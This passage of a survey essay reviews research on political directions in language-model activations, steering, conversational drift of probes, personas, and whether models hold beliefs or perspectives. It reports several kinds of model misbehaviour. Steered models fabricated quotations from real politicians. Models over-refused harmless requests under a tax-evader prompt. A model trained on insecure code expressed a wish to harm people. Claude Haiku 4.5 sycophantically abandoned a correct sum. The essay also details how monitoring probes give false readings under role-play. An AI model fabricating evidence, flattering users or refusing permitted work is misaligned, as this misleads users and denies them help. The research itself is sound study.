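where θ is the probe's weights, σ is the usual spread of the head's activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. They applied it at every token, in between 16 and 96 heads at once, while the models wrote 1,134 statements on issues such as abortion and gun control. GPT-4o rated the slant of each statement, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people with mixed politics. The correlation between α and the slant reached 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering therefore worked on average but left a lot of variation, and values of α beyond 30 in either direction produced incoherent text.

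### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress instead of voting records, which show where politicians stand but not how they talk. It also used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

Tam then trained a probe on the activations at each of the model's 32 layers. In the first few layers the probes did little better than guessing, but from layer 14 onward they separated the parties well. At layer 18 the AUC was 0.945. This is the probability that the probe scores a random Republican's tweet as more Republican than a random Democrat's, so guessing would give 0.5. A more cautious estimate, from tweets outside the training data, was 0.935.

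Tam concludes that the model encodes much more about party than its answers show. That is probably true, but comparing the probe's AUC with the model's accuracy exaggerates the gap. AUC measures only how well the tweets are ranked, while accuracy measures how often they are classified correctly. If the probe's scores follow bell curves with the separation that Tam reports, classifying tweets by those scores would be right about 83% of the time. The probe was also trained on labelled tweets, while the model answered without examples. A fairer test would include some labelled tweets in the prompt.

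Tam steered the model by pushing its activations at layer 18 along the probe's direction while it continued 150 openings. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of fairer health care for everyone after a push to the left, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. Steering also changed the answers to some questions that weren't openly political. Asked where to move in the United States, the model named Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cities including Oklahoma City, Omaha and Tulsa when pushed right. Its advice on buying a car hardly changed.

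The model also invented evidence. The push to the right produced a quotation in which a real Republican congressman predicted a tax increase of 20–30%, and a push to the left produced one from Barack Obama about the Supreme Court. Tam could find no source for such statements. The pushes can't be the only cause, because one text had a made-up newspaper byline even after Tam had removed the partisan direction. Still, a developer who steers a model toward a conservative or liberal answer could get the intended opinion with false evidence.

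The reversals were not fully reliable either. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the push to the right produced an argument that a court of 13 judges would be constitutional, which is closer to the American liberal position.

### What decoding and steering show

A probe can find information that a model doesn't need for its task. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) asked models to reverse the letters in politicians' names. This task doesn't require political knowledge, but probes still recovered the politicians' ideology from the activations, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.77. The result meets only the first of Millière and Buckner's two conditions for representation, since it gives no evidence that the model uses the information.

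It also complicates the first experiment with politicians. A model given Elizabeth Warren's name may activate what it has learned about her, including her party, before it does anything like taking her point of view. The transfer to news outlets doesn't rule this out, because those prompts also contained names.

A second paper by Tam, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), suggests that training can weaken the link between partisan information and what a model writes. Tam compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the post-trained one and used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Each feature is active on only a few texts and often has a recognizable theme. One feature responded to attacks on Joe Biden and another to progressive advocacy.

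The base model called federal diversity programs "a joke" when the first of these features was added and "a moral imperative" when the second was added. The post-trained model described the programs neutrally in both cases. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan information in the model but stops it from affecting the text.

"Severs" seems too strong, because the same post-trained model reversed its stance when Tam pushed it along the whole partisan direction. At equal nominal strength, each of the two features moved the probe's reading only about a tenth as far as the whole direction did. That smaller push swayed the base model but not the post-trained one, which fits a weakened connection better than a severed one.

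Steering can show that a direction influences the text. But it often pushes activations beyond their ordinary range, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the direction in normal use. It also doesn't show that the model endorses the perspective. Steering a model toward a conservative perspective works much like instructing it to write like a conservative, and following that instruction doesn't mean the model agrees with conservatives.

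A model's output can also differ from what it encodes internally. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied debates among several copies of a model, in which some copies switch to the majority's answer. Copies that switched could still represent the premise behind their original answer. The paper calls this "a represented premise, not a belief". Whether any internal state should be called a belief is a separate question.

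The result also depends on where researchers take the readout. In one check, a coordinator told the model which answer letter to report, regardless of its own answer. At the point where the model stated that letter, the readout ranked the model's own choice first in none of 1,000 cases. The readout there seems to have reflected the answer the model was giving rather than the one it preferred.

Finally, a probe may measure something other than what its label suggests. When Tam gave the post-trained Llama 84 openings on political and other subjects, the model's average reading on the partisan scale was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average tweet by a Republican (0.080). Anyone monitoring it with this probe would have reported a Republican bias, although the model's text was balanced. A small part of the reading came from a feature that responds to numbered points, citations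 and formal phrasing. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that activated this feature most. The source of the largest part of the reading is unclear.

### What removal left behind

Removing the partisan direction made only some of the model's text neutral, which suggests that the direction did not hold everything that made the text partisan. The model completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of his career. But it continued "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care", and it still called the repeal of Obamacare a public health crisis.

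Tam offers several explanations. A political lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, so that no single direction contains it. Or partisanship may occupy more than one direction at layer 18. Tam sees a sign of this in the poor performance (AUC 0.715) of a simpler direction, drawn from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one. Later layers may also rebuild the partisan information from other traces.

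The openings may partly explain this. "Medicare for All would" is likely to be completed with a prediction, and a short prediction will usually favor one side even if no partisan information remains.

More probes could help distinguish these explanations. If a new probe at layer 18 could still tell the parties apart after the removal, the information must lie along other directions too. If that probe failed but one at layer 25 succeeded, the later layers must have rebuilt the information. A developer who removes a direction still has to check the model's answers for neutrality.

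### Other countries, languages and tasks

Most of this work uses American politics, where one left–right scale captures a large share of the disagreement. To see whether the results extend to Europe, Nourji trained new probes on the voting scores of 695 members of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2004. These are the rank correlations for the best head in each model:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
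|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The age of the European data doesn't explain the difference, because American politicians from the same years scored between 0.80 and 0.87. Nourji suggests that English-language training text may mention European members less often. The same heads tended to be the most predictive for both Americans and Europeans, which shows that the information lies in similar places. But Nourji trained separate probes for Europe, so a direction learned from American politicians might still rank Europeans badly.

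Directions learned from English text can work in other languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used them to shift Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the Political Compass Test in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. But at one of the stronger settings, when they steered the model to the left in Turkish, an average of 33 of the 62 propositions got no usable answer, compared with fewer than one before steering. In Slovenian, the average after steering was about one. Shifting the Turkish answers also doesn't show that the direction matches Turkish politics, because the questions came from the same Western-centered test.

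A person's political perspective affects how they judge other people's statements, as well as what they say themselves. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in models by having them label 240 policy statements as liberal, neutral or conservative. Llama 2 labeled most of the statements liberal when steered to the right and most of them conservative when steered to the left. The point it treated as neutral seemed to have shifted in the direction of the steering. Qwen 2.5 mostly did the same, but Llama 3.1 usually did the opposite, labeling more statements liberal when steered to the left.

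Steering had little effect on a different task, in which the models predicted whether a voter described as liberal or conservative would choose Biden or Trump. Zhang takes this as evidence that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. A simpler explanation is that the prompt had already stated the voter's politics, so there was little left for steering to change.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

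Researchers usually train a probe on short texts and assume that its direction keeps the same meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, gave the model each question with both answers, and trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones. The general questions were about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

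They measured how well the probe separated the answers by a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (reading for the true answer − reading for the false answer)

If the probe scores the true answer to a question at 2 and the false one at −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 1.5, the question instead subtracts 2.5, and the probe now classifies the false answer as factual.

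In the first test, the user told the model that it was "opposite day", and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The probe's readings reversed too. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model should give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, so that opposite day no longer reversed its readings.

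The retrained probe still failed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the probe's readings had flipped for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The chakra conversation is the clearer case because it is harder to agree on the true answers to questions about a model's consciousness.

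The change appears to depend on the role the model is playing. It occurred even when the researchers replayed a scripted conversation that Gemma had not written. In a script where two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request had much less effect. The flips were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in one with 4 billion, so larger models may be more prone to them.

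Lampinen and colleagues interpret the results as role-play, in which the model's activations reorganize to suit the character it is playing. On this reading, the "factual" direction may partly track what that character would call true. The direction would then be interesting for studying perspectives but unreliable for detecting falsehoods.

Steering can fail for the same reason. Steering that made the model answer "yes" more often at the start made it answer "yes" less often after the chakra conversation. It still worked as intended after the conversation about consciousness, so a successful test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

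The experiments covered factuality and ethics in a small number of conversations. They did not test political directions, but political probes depend on the same assumption. Suppose a company trains a probe on single letters from North and South and uses it to monitor long conversations about elder care. After the model has played a stern grandmother from North for 20 turns, the direction the probe learned may no longer separate the two outlooks.

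A check on unrelated examples might miss the problem, since the general questions stayed stable while the relevant ones flipped. The company would need to test labelled examples about elder care at several points in the conversation and in several roles.

### Voices in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers. The steps often read like a discussion, with questions, objections and changes of plan.

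Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, propose that these models reason better because they simulate a debate among different perspectives. They gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction-following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to an ordinary assistant from the same family as each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behavior in the reasoning. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, in how often each behavior appeared, after an adjustment for the length of the text:

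| | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering its own question | 35 | 46 |
| Shift of perspective | 21 | 38 |
| Conflict of perspectives | Not listed as significant | 29 |
| Reconciling views | 19 | 34 |

DeepSeek-R1 showed more of these behaviors on harder problems. Gemini also divided each text into separate voices and described their personalities. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini identified seven voices, including one that proposed new wordings and one that objected when a proposal added ideas that were not in the original.

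To test whether conversational behavior helps, the researchers steered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, using a feature that marks surprise, as in "Oh!". The model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised the share of puzzles solved from 27.1% to 54.8%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 23.8%. Shifts and conflicts of perspective became more common as accuracy rose.

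The training experiments began with a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B. The researchers rewarded it for correct answers and proper formatting, but never for sounding like a conversation. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on Countdown rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them.

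In another experiment, the researchers first trained models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, all with correct answers, and then applied the same rewards. After 40 steps, the Qwen model that had started with dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the one that had started with monologues. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. But the Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

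### Perspectives or a style of checking

These results are good evidence that conversational reasoning helps small models solve puzzles. They are much weaker evidence of several perspectives in Camp's sense of stable ways of noticing and explaining things. The study counts any change to "a different idea, viewpoint, assumption, or approach" as a shift of perspective, and "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict. By these definitions, a person shows both a conflict and a shift of perspective if they try addition, see that it gives the wrong total and switch to multiplication.

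The steering results suggest the same thing. Strengthening the surprise feature added about 5.8 explicit checks of the result to each piece of reasoning, but only about 1.2 shifts and 1.1 conflicts. The comparison is rough because only the figures for shifts and conflicts account for the length of the text. Still, the player in this game can test every attempt against the target, so more checking could explain much of the gain without any difference in outlook.

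Suppose a model reasons about the daughter's question as follows: "Could she hire a nurse? Wait, the flat has no spare room. But there may be a good care home nearby." This reasoning would count as at least two shifts and a conflict, yet every step reflects the practical concerns that Daniel starts from. Ruth's first thought, about what the mother did for her children, never appears. A calm paragraph that explained both outlooks would score lower for shifts and conflict, even though it contained more perspectives.

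The division into voices needs similar caution. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real numbers, and it assigned 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But those transcripts had several real speakers. When one model wrote the whole text, there is no record of who said what, and a judge asked to find voices may treat each change of tone as a different speaker.

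A stronger test would follow a supposed voice across problems. If the voice that objects to careless wording in a poem also noticed and explained different things from the other voices in a dispute about elder care, it would have some of the stability that Camp requires. The study reports differences between voices within a piece of reasoning, but those differences could disappear when the next problem begins. Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

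There is also no evidence that the voices track the views of any real group. The problems mostly had correct answers or explicit instructions to follow, and the only political task in the training experiments was to tell true headlines from false ones. Gemini's descriptions of the voices covered personality and expertise but did not compare them with the views of any population. To show that a model's reasoning about elder care represents people in South, researchers would need to interview people there about their views, then measure the reasoning's coverage and validity as they would for a finished answer.

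Rewarding correct answers may reduce this kind of representation. Qwen shifted perspective less often once it could solve the puzzles without doing so. That is an improvement in arithmetic, but in a disagreement about values, the view that doesn't change the model's final answer may be the one a minority holds.

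## Judging whether a model has a perspective of its own

Researchers can find a political outlook in a model's activations, and several voices in its reasoning, without learning whether any outlook is the model's own. Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot about her frail mother, and it advises taking her in because parents cared for their children. That advice might come from an outlook as settled as Ruth's, or from the way the daughter phrased her question, in which case another phrasing might have produced Daniel's reasons.

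### Network, Assistant or conversation

"The model" could mean the network, whose weights serve every user; the Assistant, the character that post-training brings out; or a single conversation, with everything said in it so far. If the chatbot gives Ruth's reasons to one user and Daniel's to another, and sticks to them throughout each conversation, then each conversation might have a settled outlook on elder care even though the network does not.

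In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people who talk to a chatbot are talking to a virtual entity tied to that conversation's memory. The weights are only numbers until a machine runs them. A company may also move a conversation to another machine, or even another model, without seeming to end it. The program links each reply to the next by passing on the conversation so far.

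Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a programmer could have two models write alternate tokens of the same reply. He expects the text would still make sense and concludes that such a thread exists for at most one token at a time. But the example doesn't clearly count against Chalmers, who ties the thread to the conversation's history rather than to any one set of weights.

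### Role-play and persona selection

Shanahan treats a chatbot's behavior as role-play. A network can play a distribution of characters at once, because many characters would fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence rules some out. The daughter's answer expresses the perspective of whichever character emerged, and a second run might produce a different character. On this account, the network need not have views of its own behind the part, unlike an actor.

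Shanahan thinks talk of belief fits better as AI systems become more sophisticated. A bare model may encode knowledge, but he finds it misleading to say it has beliefs, because it does nothing by itself. He thinks the word fits a chatbot better, but still only with caveats.

In the persona selection account, training shapes one character in particular, the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply, and training makes the Assistant more like that character. This would explain why a model that researchers trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. When the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, the same training didn't have this effect, presumably because following such a request isn't a sign of malice.

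On this account, ordinary answers express the Assistant's perspective, and an answer in the role of another person expresses that person's perspective as the model imagines it. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to speak of the Assistant's beliefs and values, as readers do with characters in a novel. This helps predict what the Assistant will do. It doesn't settle whether anyone holds the perspective, since readers can agree about what Hamlet believes without thinking he exists.

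A single odd answer is weak evidence of an outlook, because it may not express even the Assistant's perspective. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, either the character or the author may be mistaken. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was wrong, and then apologized and said it was right. They suspect that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant.

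They are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior the account explains. At one extreme, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to pursue them. At the other, it works like a simulation engine, with no aims beyond producing plausible behavior for the Assistant. If the first were true, nobody could learn the network's perspective just by asking the Assistant for its views.

### Belief as whatever explains behavior

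A perspective is more than a set of beliefs, but a system that believes nothing could hardly have one. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires.

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behavior, assuming it acts rationally. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne presents this idea through an Ideal Interpreter, an idealized human who can discover exactly what someone believes and desires. On this view, there is nothing more to the person's beliefs than what the interpreter can discover.

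Interpretationism is attractive mainly because it separates clear cases correctly. Beliefs and desires help to explain what people do, but not what apples do. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that language models are like people in this respect when they use a new name to refer to something, because attributing beliefs and intentions explains this more easily than the details of the program do. They conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs, though they don't claim to have proved interpretationism itself.

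Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well beliefs predict what models do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly the werewolf), and social-science experiments with results for the model to forecast. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including probability estimates, decisions and bets. They then looked for a single number, z, that would predict all 16, and interpreted it as the strength of the model's belief. When a prompt gave a threshold, τ, above which the model should act, they used the formula

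logit P(act) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(τ)),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), α is a general bias towards acting, and β measures how closely decisions follow the belief.

Suppose a model believes with probability 0.4 that a patient has kidney disease, and α is 0. If the prompt's rule is to test anyone whose risk is above one third, a model with β = 4 recommends the test 76% of the time. If the threshold is one half, it recommends the test 16% of the time. A model with β = 0.5 recommends it 54% of the time at the first threshold and 45% at the second, so an observer who knew its belief could infer little about its decisions.

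For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from the probability estimates predicted the decisions well, and the decisions predicted the estimates. These models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure of how often the predictions rank outputs correctly, while less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. The formula also worked for capable models on subjects and types of decision that Smolin and Wilder left out when fitting it.

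They also let models reason for a while and then split each conversation into separate copies. The models' beliefs changed meaningfully as they reasoned, so it sometimes makes more sense to attribute a belief to a conversation than to the network.

This is strong evidence that belief is a useful concept for predicting how capable models behave. But each number summarizes one judgment about one patient, game or experiment. A perspective has to connect judgments about different things, including questions of value that have no recorded answer.

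Critics complain that interpretationism makes belief too easy to have. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers notes that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map behaves as if it believed that the apartment had a certain layout. He therefore claims only that a system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behavior as showing the corresponding belief, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. This lets people explain a model's behavior by its quasi-beliefs without first settling that question.

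Congdon replies that the concept has limited use if one prompt can reverse a quasi-belief, as he says happens when a user tells a model to act as a villain. The example seems unfair, because an actor can also speak a villain's lines on request, and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs. Cases where a model's views change without anyone asking it to play a role are harder for Chalmers.

### Belief as an internal state

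Representationalists require more than the right behavior. They hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and functions as a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models have internal representations. One of their examples is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

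Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that such states function as beliefs. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat, because if a slight rewording changes what a model does, its representations may not guide its behavior reliably enough. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. If the second reply is right, the model could still have beliefs, but its answers would be poor evidence of them. A chatbot that gave Ruth's reasons because it expected the daughter to like them wouldn't necessarily agree with them.

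A model may also represent something without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not all representations are beliefs, even in minds that have beliefs. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions whether researchers can identify beliefs just by examining a network's internal states. So representationalists, too, probably need to study what a model does in a range of situations.

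### Full attribution and the case against it

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the more generous view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understands and answers when someone asks it for the capital of France. They argue that understanding and answering go together with knowledge, beliefs and goals, and conclude that ChatGPT has these too.

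Cappelen and Dever also reject two popular objections to the idea that models have minds. They argue that people who call a model "just autocomplete" don't justify the word "just", and they compare this to calling a van Gogh just pigment in oil. They also argue that strange mistakes don't show that a model has no mind, since children often make things up or give irrelevant answers.

A skeptic can reply that the opening observation assumes the conclusion, because the dispute is partly about whether ChatGPT understands anything. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a model has a perspective, because a believer could have thousands of largely unrelated opinions.

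Deflationists deny that models have mental states. Some argue from unreliable performance, just as a tutor might doubt that a student understands arithmetic if the student does well on the tutor's tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Others argue from how models are made. For example, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

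*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) answers both arguments. A failure is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letters, which is more like a problem with eyesight than with reasoning. As for origins, saying that a model predicts the next token doesn't rule out that it has beliefs, just as describing a person's neurons doesn't rule out that the person has beliefs. Predicting the next word of a logical argument may even require logical reasoning.

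But Grzankowski and colleagues don't reject every argument of this kind. They accept that training on people's descriptions of conscious experience plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions, without supposing that it is conscious. They therefore urge more caution about attributing consciousness than about attributing beliefs and desires, which they accept unless there is evidence against them. Similar caution seems right for a model's answers to questionnaires about the world. A model has learned from many people's statements about whether life is good, so it could produce one that is unconnected to anything else it does.

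### Four tests

Supporters of these positions could agree on much of what would count as evidence, though no experiment can decide between the positions. Four tests follow from the arguments above and from Camp's description of a perspective as a standing disposition.

A perspective should be stable when irrelevant things change. A tester can ask the model about frail parents after a conversation about chess, or in a different format. Changes like these shifted GPT-3.5's values in experiments. Telling the model to play a villain isn't a fair test, since people with firm views can play villains too.

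The model's views on different topics should also fit together. If it talks about frail parents as Ruth does, an observer should be able to predict what it will say about a son who never visits. Researchers could adapt Smolin and Wilder's method by estimating a model's outlook from its answers on some topics, then predicting its answers on others from that estimate.

A perspective should affect what a model does as well as what it says when asked for its views. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports mixed results. Models whose training made them see themselves as worthless mentioned their own needs less often than models with the opposite training, by 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of models and 6.9 in another. Other beliefs had smaller effects on this task, so the content of the belief seems to have mattered.

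On several other tasks, only the general tone of the belief mattered. Any kind of negative belief changed the models' confidence and their tendency to give up on hard problems. Contrary to the prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavorable divisions more often. Conformity didn't change. A tester who compared only one negative belief with one positive belief could easily mistake a generally negative tone for a particular view of the world.

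Finally, a view should withstand repeated questioning but respond to relevant evidence. The philosopher Grace Helton, whom Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, argues that people believe something only if they can change their minds in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, but its answers can. A tester should therefore try two challenges, first asking "Are you sure?" several times without adding anything, then mentioning that the mother walked out when the children were small. A model with Ruth's outlook should change its advice only in the second case.

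The philosophical positions would interpret the results differently:

| Position | If the model passes all four tests | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | It has a perspective | It has no overall perspective, though single conversations might |
| Representationalism | It probably has one, if suitable internal states produce the pattern | It may represent views without believing them |
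| Full attribution | Its beliefs form a stable outlook | It still has beliefs, but they are unstable or poorly connected |
| Quasi-belief | It has a quasi-perspective, which may or may not be a real one | Attributing an outlook to it explains little |
| Deflationism | It imitates someone with a perspective very well | The failure is further evidence that it has no mind |

Grzankowski and colleagues would want to know why the model failed before accepting the last entry. But much of the disagreement makes no practical difference. A chatbot that steadily pushes families towards Ruth's view of duty affects them whether or not the pattern is a real perspective.

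### A survey of models' worldviews

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) studied views much broader than those about elder care. They gave two psychological surveys to eight models from six developers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.3. They use "belief" to mean whatever helps predict a model's behavior, and accept that such beliefs may only be quasi-beliefs.

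The first survey uses 18 statements to measure whether someone sees the world as safe or dangerous, enticing or dull, and alive or mechanical. Most of the statements also count towards an overall score for how good the world is. On average, the models scored lower than a sample of 5,171 people on all four scales. The gap was largest for "alive" and smallest for "enticing". Claude Opus 5, however, scored close to the human average for "good", "safe" and "enticing".

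The second survey has 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, morality and knowledge, with 119 possible positions. There are no human results to compare with. The eight models agreed completely on 53 positions. For example, they all described the political order as unjust and took an optimistic view of whether life is worth living. But the count of 53 overstates their agreement because it includes positions that no model ever chose. If all eight models pick the same one of three options, the count rises by three.

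The first survey's results were stable in several checks. When the researchers reworded all 18 statements, the models' scores changed by an average of 0.15 on a 0-to-5 scale. Telling the models "You are an AI agent" or "You are a philosopher" had no effect on their scores on the four scales. Telling them that they were tax accountants, or tax accountants who help clients evade taxes, had small effects.

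Answers to the second survey were less stable. Two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. The identity prompts also changed the answers more. The philosopher prompt moved models towards a spiritual view of reality, and the accountant prompt moved them towards respect for hierarchy. On the persona selection account, the first survey may measure something closer to the Assistant's own outlook, while the second also measures the role set by the prompt.

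Six of the models then held 60-message conversations with copies of themselves, under instructions that left them free to discuss anything. Afterwards, they scored higher on all four scales of the first survey. In the second survey, their answers moved away from mechanical explanations and towards moral relativism and the idea that nature is conscious. The opening instructions alone had a smaller effect. Several models ended up exchanging meditative and increasingly symbolic messages, a pattern Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

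People's views can also change over a long conversation. But the researchers didn't tell either copy to persuade the other, and they didn't compare good arguments with bad ones. The result therefore shows that models' answers can drift, but not how well their views resist argument.

The evidence about how the models act is hard to interpret. The conversations made models that had room for improvement respond more safely to harmful requests, though only marginally in one case. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the new outlook may have contributed, but a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek's model safer, so the improvement may have little to do with spiritual views.

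The tax-evader prompt made models refuse many more requests, including harmless ones. If a model simply became the character in its prompt, this prompt should have made it more willing to help with wrongdoing. One explanation is that the Assistant persona remained and treated the prompt as a warning sign. This fits persona selection better than the idea that a prompt can completely replace one character with another.

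### A perspective or a habit of answering

The low scores could come from a habit of answering questionnaires cautiously. The midpoint of each scale is 2.5, and people average above it on all four. A model that avoided strong statements and averaged 2.5 on everything would therefore look gloomier than people, even if it had no view of the world.

| Scale | People's average | Gap for a model that always averaged 2.5 |
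|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 0.85 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 1.33 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 0.51 |

Caution alone doesn't explain the results, because it would produce the largest gap for "enticing", where the gap was smallest. The low scores for "alive" might come from post-training, which may teach an assistant not to attribute minds or purposes to things and so lead it to give low ratings to the survey's statements about a living, intentional world. That wouldn't explain why the models also rated the world as less safe.

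The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". The post-trained version scored significantly lower on the first three. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm may come to represent the world as less safe. However, they tested only one pair of base and post-trained models, and can't say which part of the post-training lowered the scores.

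The base model's closeness to people doesn't show that it has a healthier outlook either. A base model continues text as people might have written it, so its average answer could match the public's even if it had no settled view. Its answers also varied more from run to run. In the terms of the first section, it may have reproduced how common each view is without holding any of them. The comparison is also limited because the people surveyed were self-selected and mostly American.

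The best way to tell a perspective from a habit would be to test the model with something other than a questionnaire. Lopez-Sola and colleagues imagine a user who wonders whether to give another chance to someone who treated them unfairly. A model that sees people as selfish might advise caution, while one that sees them as good might encourage forgiveness. Researchers could collect models' advice on hundreds of such cases, including whether a daughter should trust a stranger to live with her frail mother, and check whether each model's survey scores predict its advice.

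With only eight models, a correlation could easily arise by chance. A stronger experiment would train copies of one model to give higher or lower ratings for safety, then compare their advice. If the advice stayed the same, the ratings would look like a habit in how the model answers questionnaires. If the advice changed only in cases that depend on whether strangers are dangerous, interpretationists would have good reason to call the ratings part of a perspective. Deflationists could still call this imitation, but they would have to refer to the same outlook to predict the model's behavior.

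## Asking where a model speaks from

A chatbot's advice comes from particular people and texts, even if the chatbot believes nothing. If it tells the daughter to ask a social worker before she takes her mother in, the advice assumes a country with social workers, and that assumption came from someone's writing or ratings. Positionality is the social and historical place a person speaks or writes from, which they can state and others can dispute.

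People have given three answers to the question of where a model speaks from. One is that it speaks from nowhere, as a neutral instrument. Another is that it speaks from everywhere, because it has learned from so many people that no single outlook dominates. The third is that it speaks from somewhere in particular, like any human author.

### The view from nowhere

The phrase is the title of a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had set out many of its ideas in earlier lectures. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) describes objectivity as a method in which a person steps back from their view of something and forms a new picture that includes the old view and its relation to the world. They can then step back again.

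Physics shows how far this can go. People first notice that how a thing looks depends on how its properties affect their bodies. They then notice that the same properties affect other objects and would exist even if nobody were looking. Finally, they describe those properties without mentioning how anything looks, feels or tastes. A creature with completely different senses could understand the result, provided it could reason and do mathematics.

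But the method leaves out the points of view that people stepped back from, and Nagel insists that these are also part of reality. He argues that to understand minds objectively, each person must grasp all human perspectives, including their own, "without depriving them of their character as perspectives". He expects even this understanding to be incomplete. The later book's theme, which Bernard Williams quotes in *A Passion for the Beyond* (London Review of Books), is how to combine one person's perspective with an objective view of a world that contains that person. So Nagel treats the view from nowhere as something to move towards, and doesn't claim that anyone has reached it.

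*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) says that companies selling language models present them as even-handed tools with no position, apart from some bias that engineers can reduce. This account is slightly unfair. Anthropic publishes the values it wants Claude to have, which is a stated position, and a test of even-handedness can show that a model treats two sides alike without showing that it has no position.

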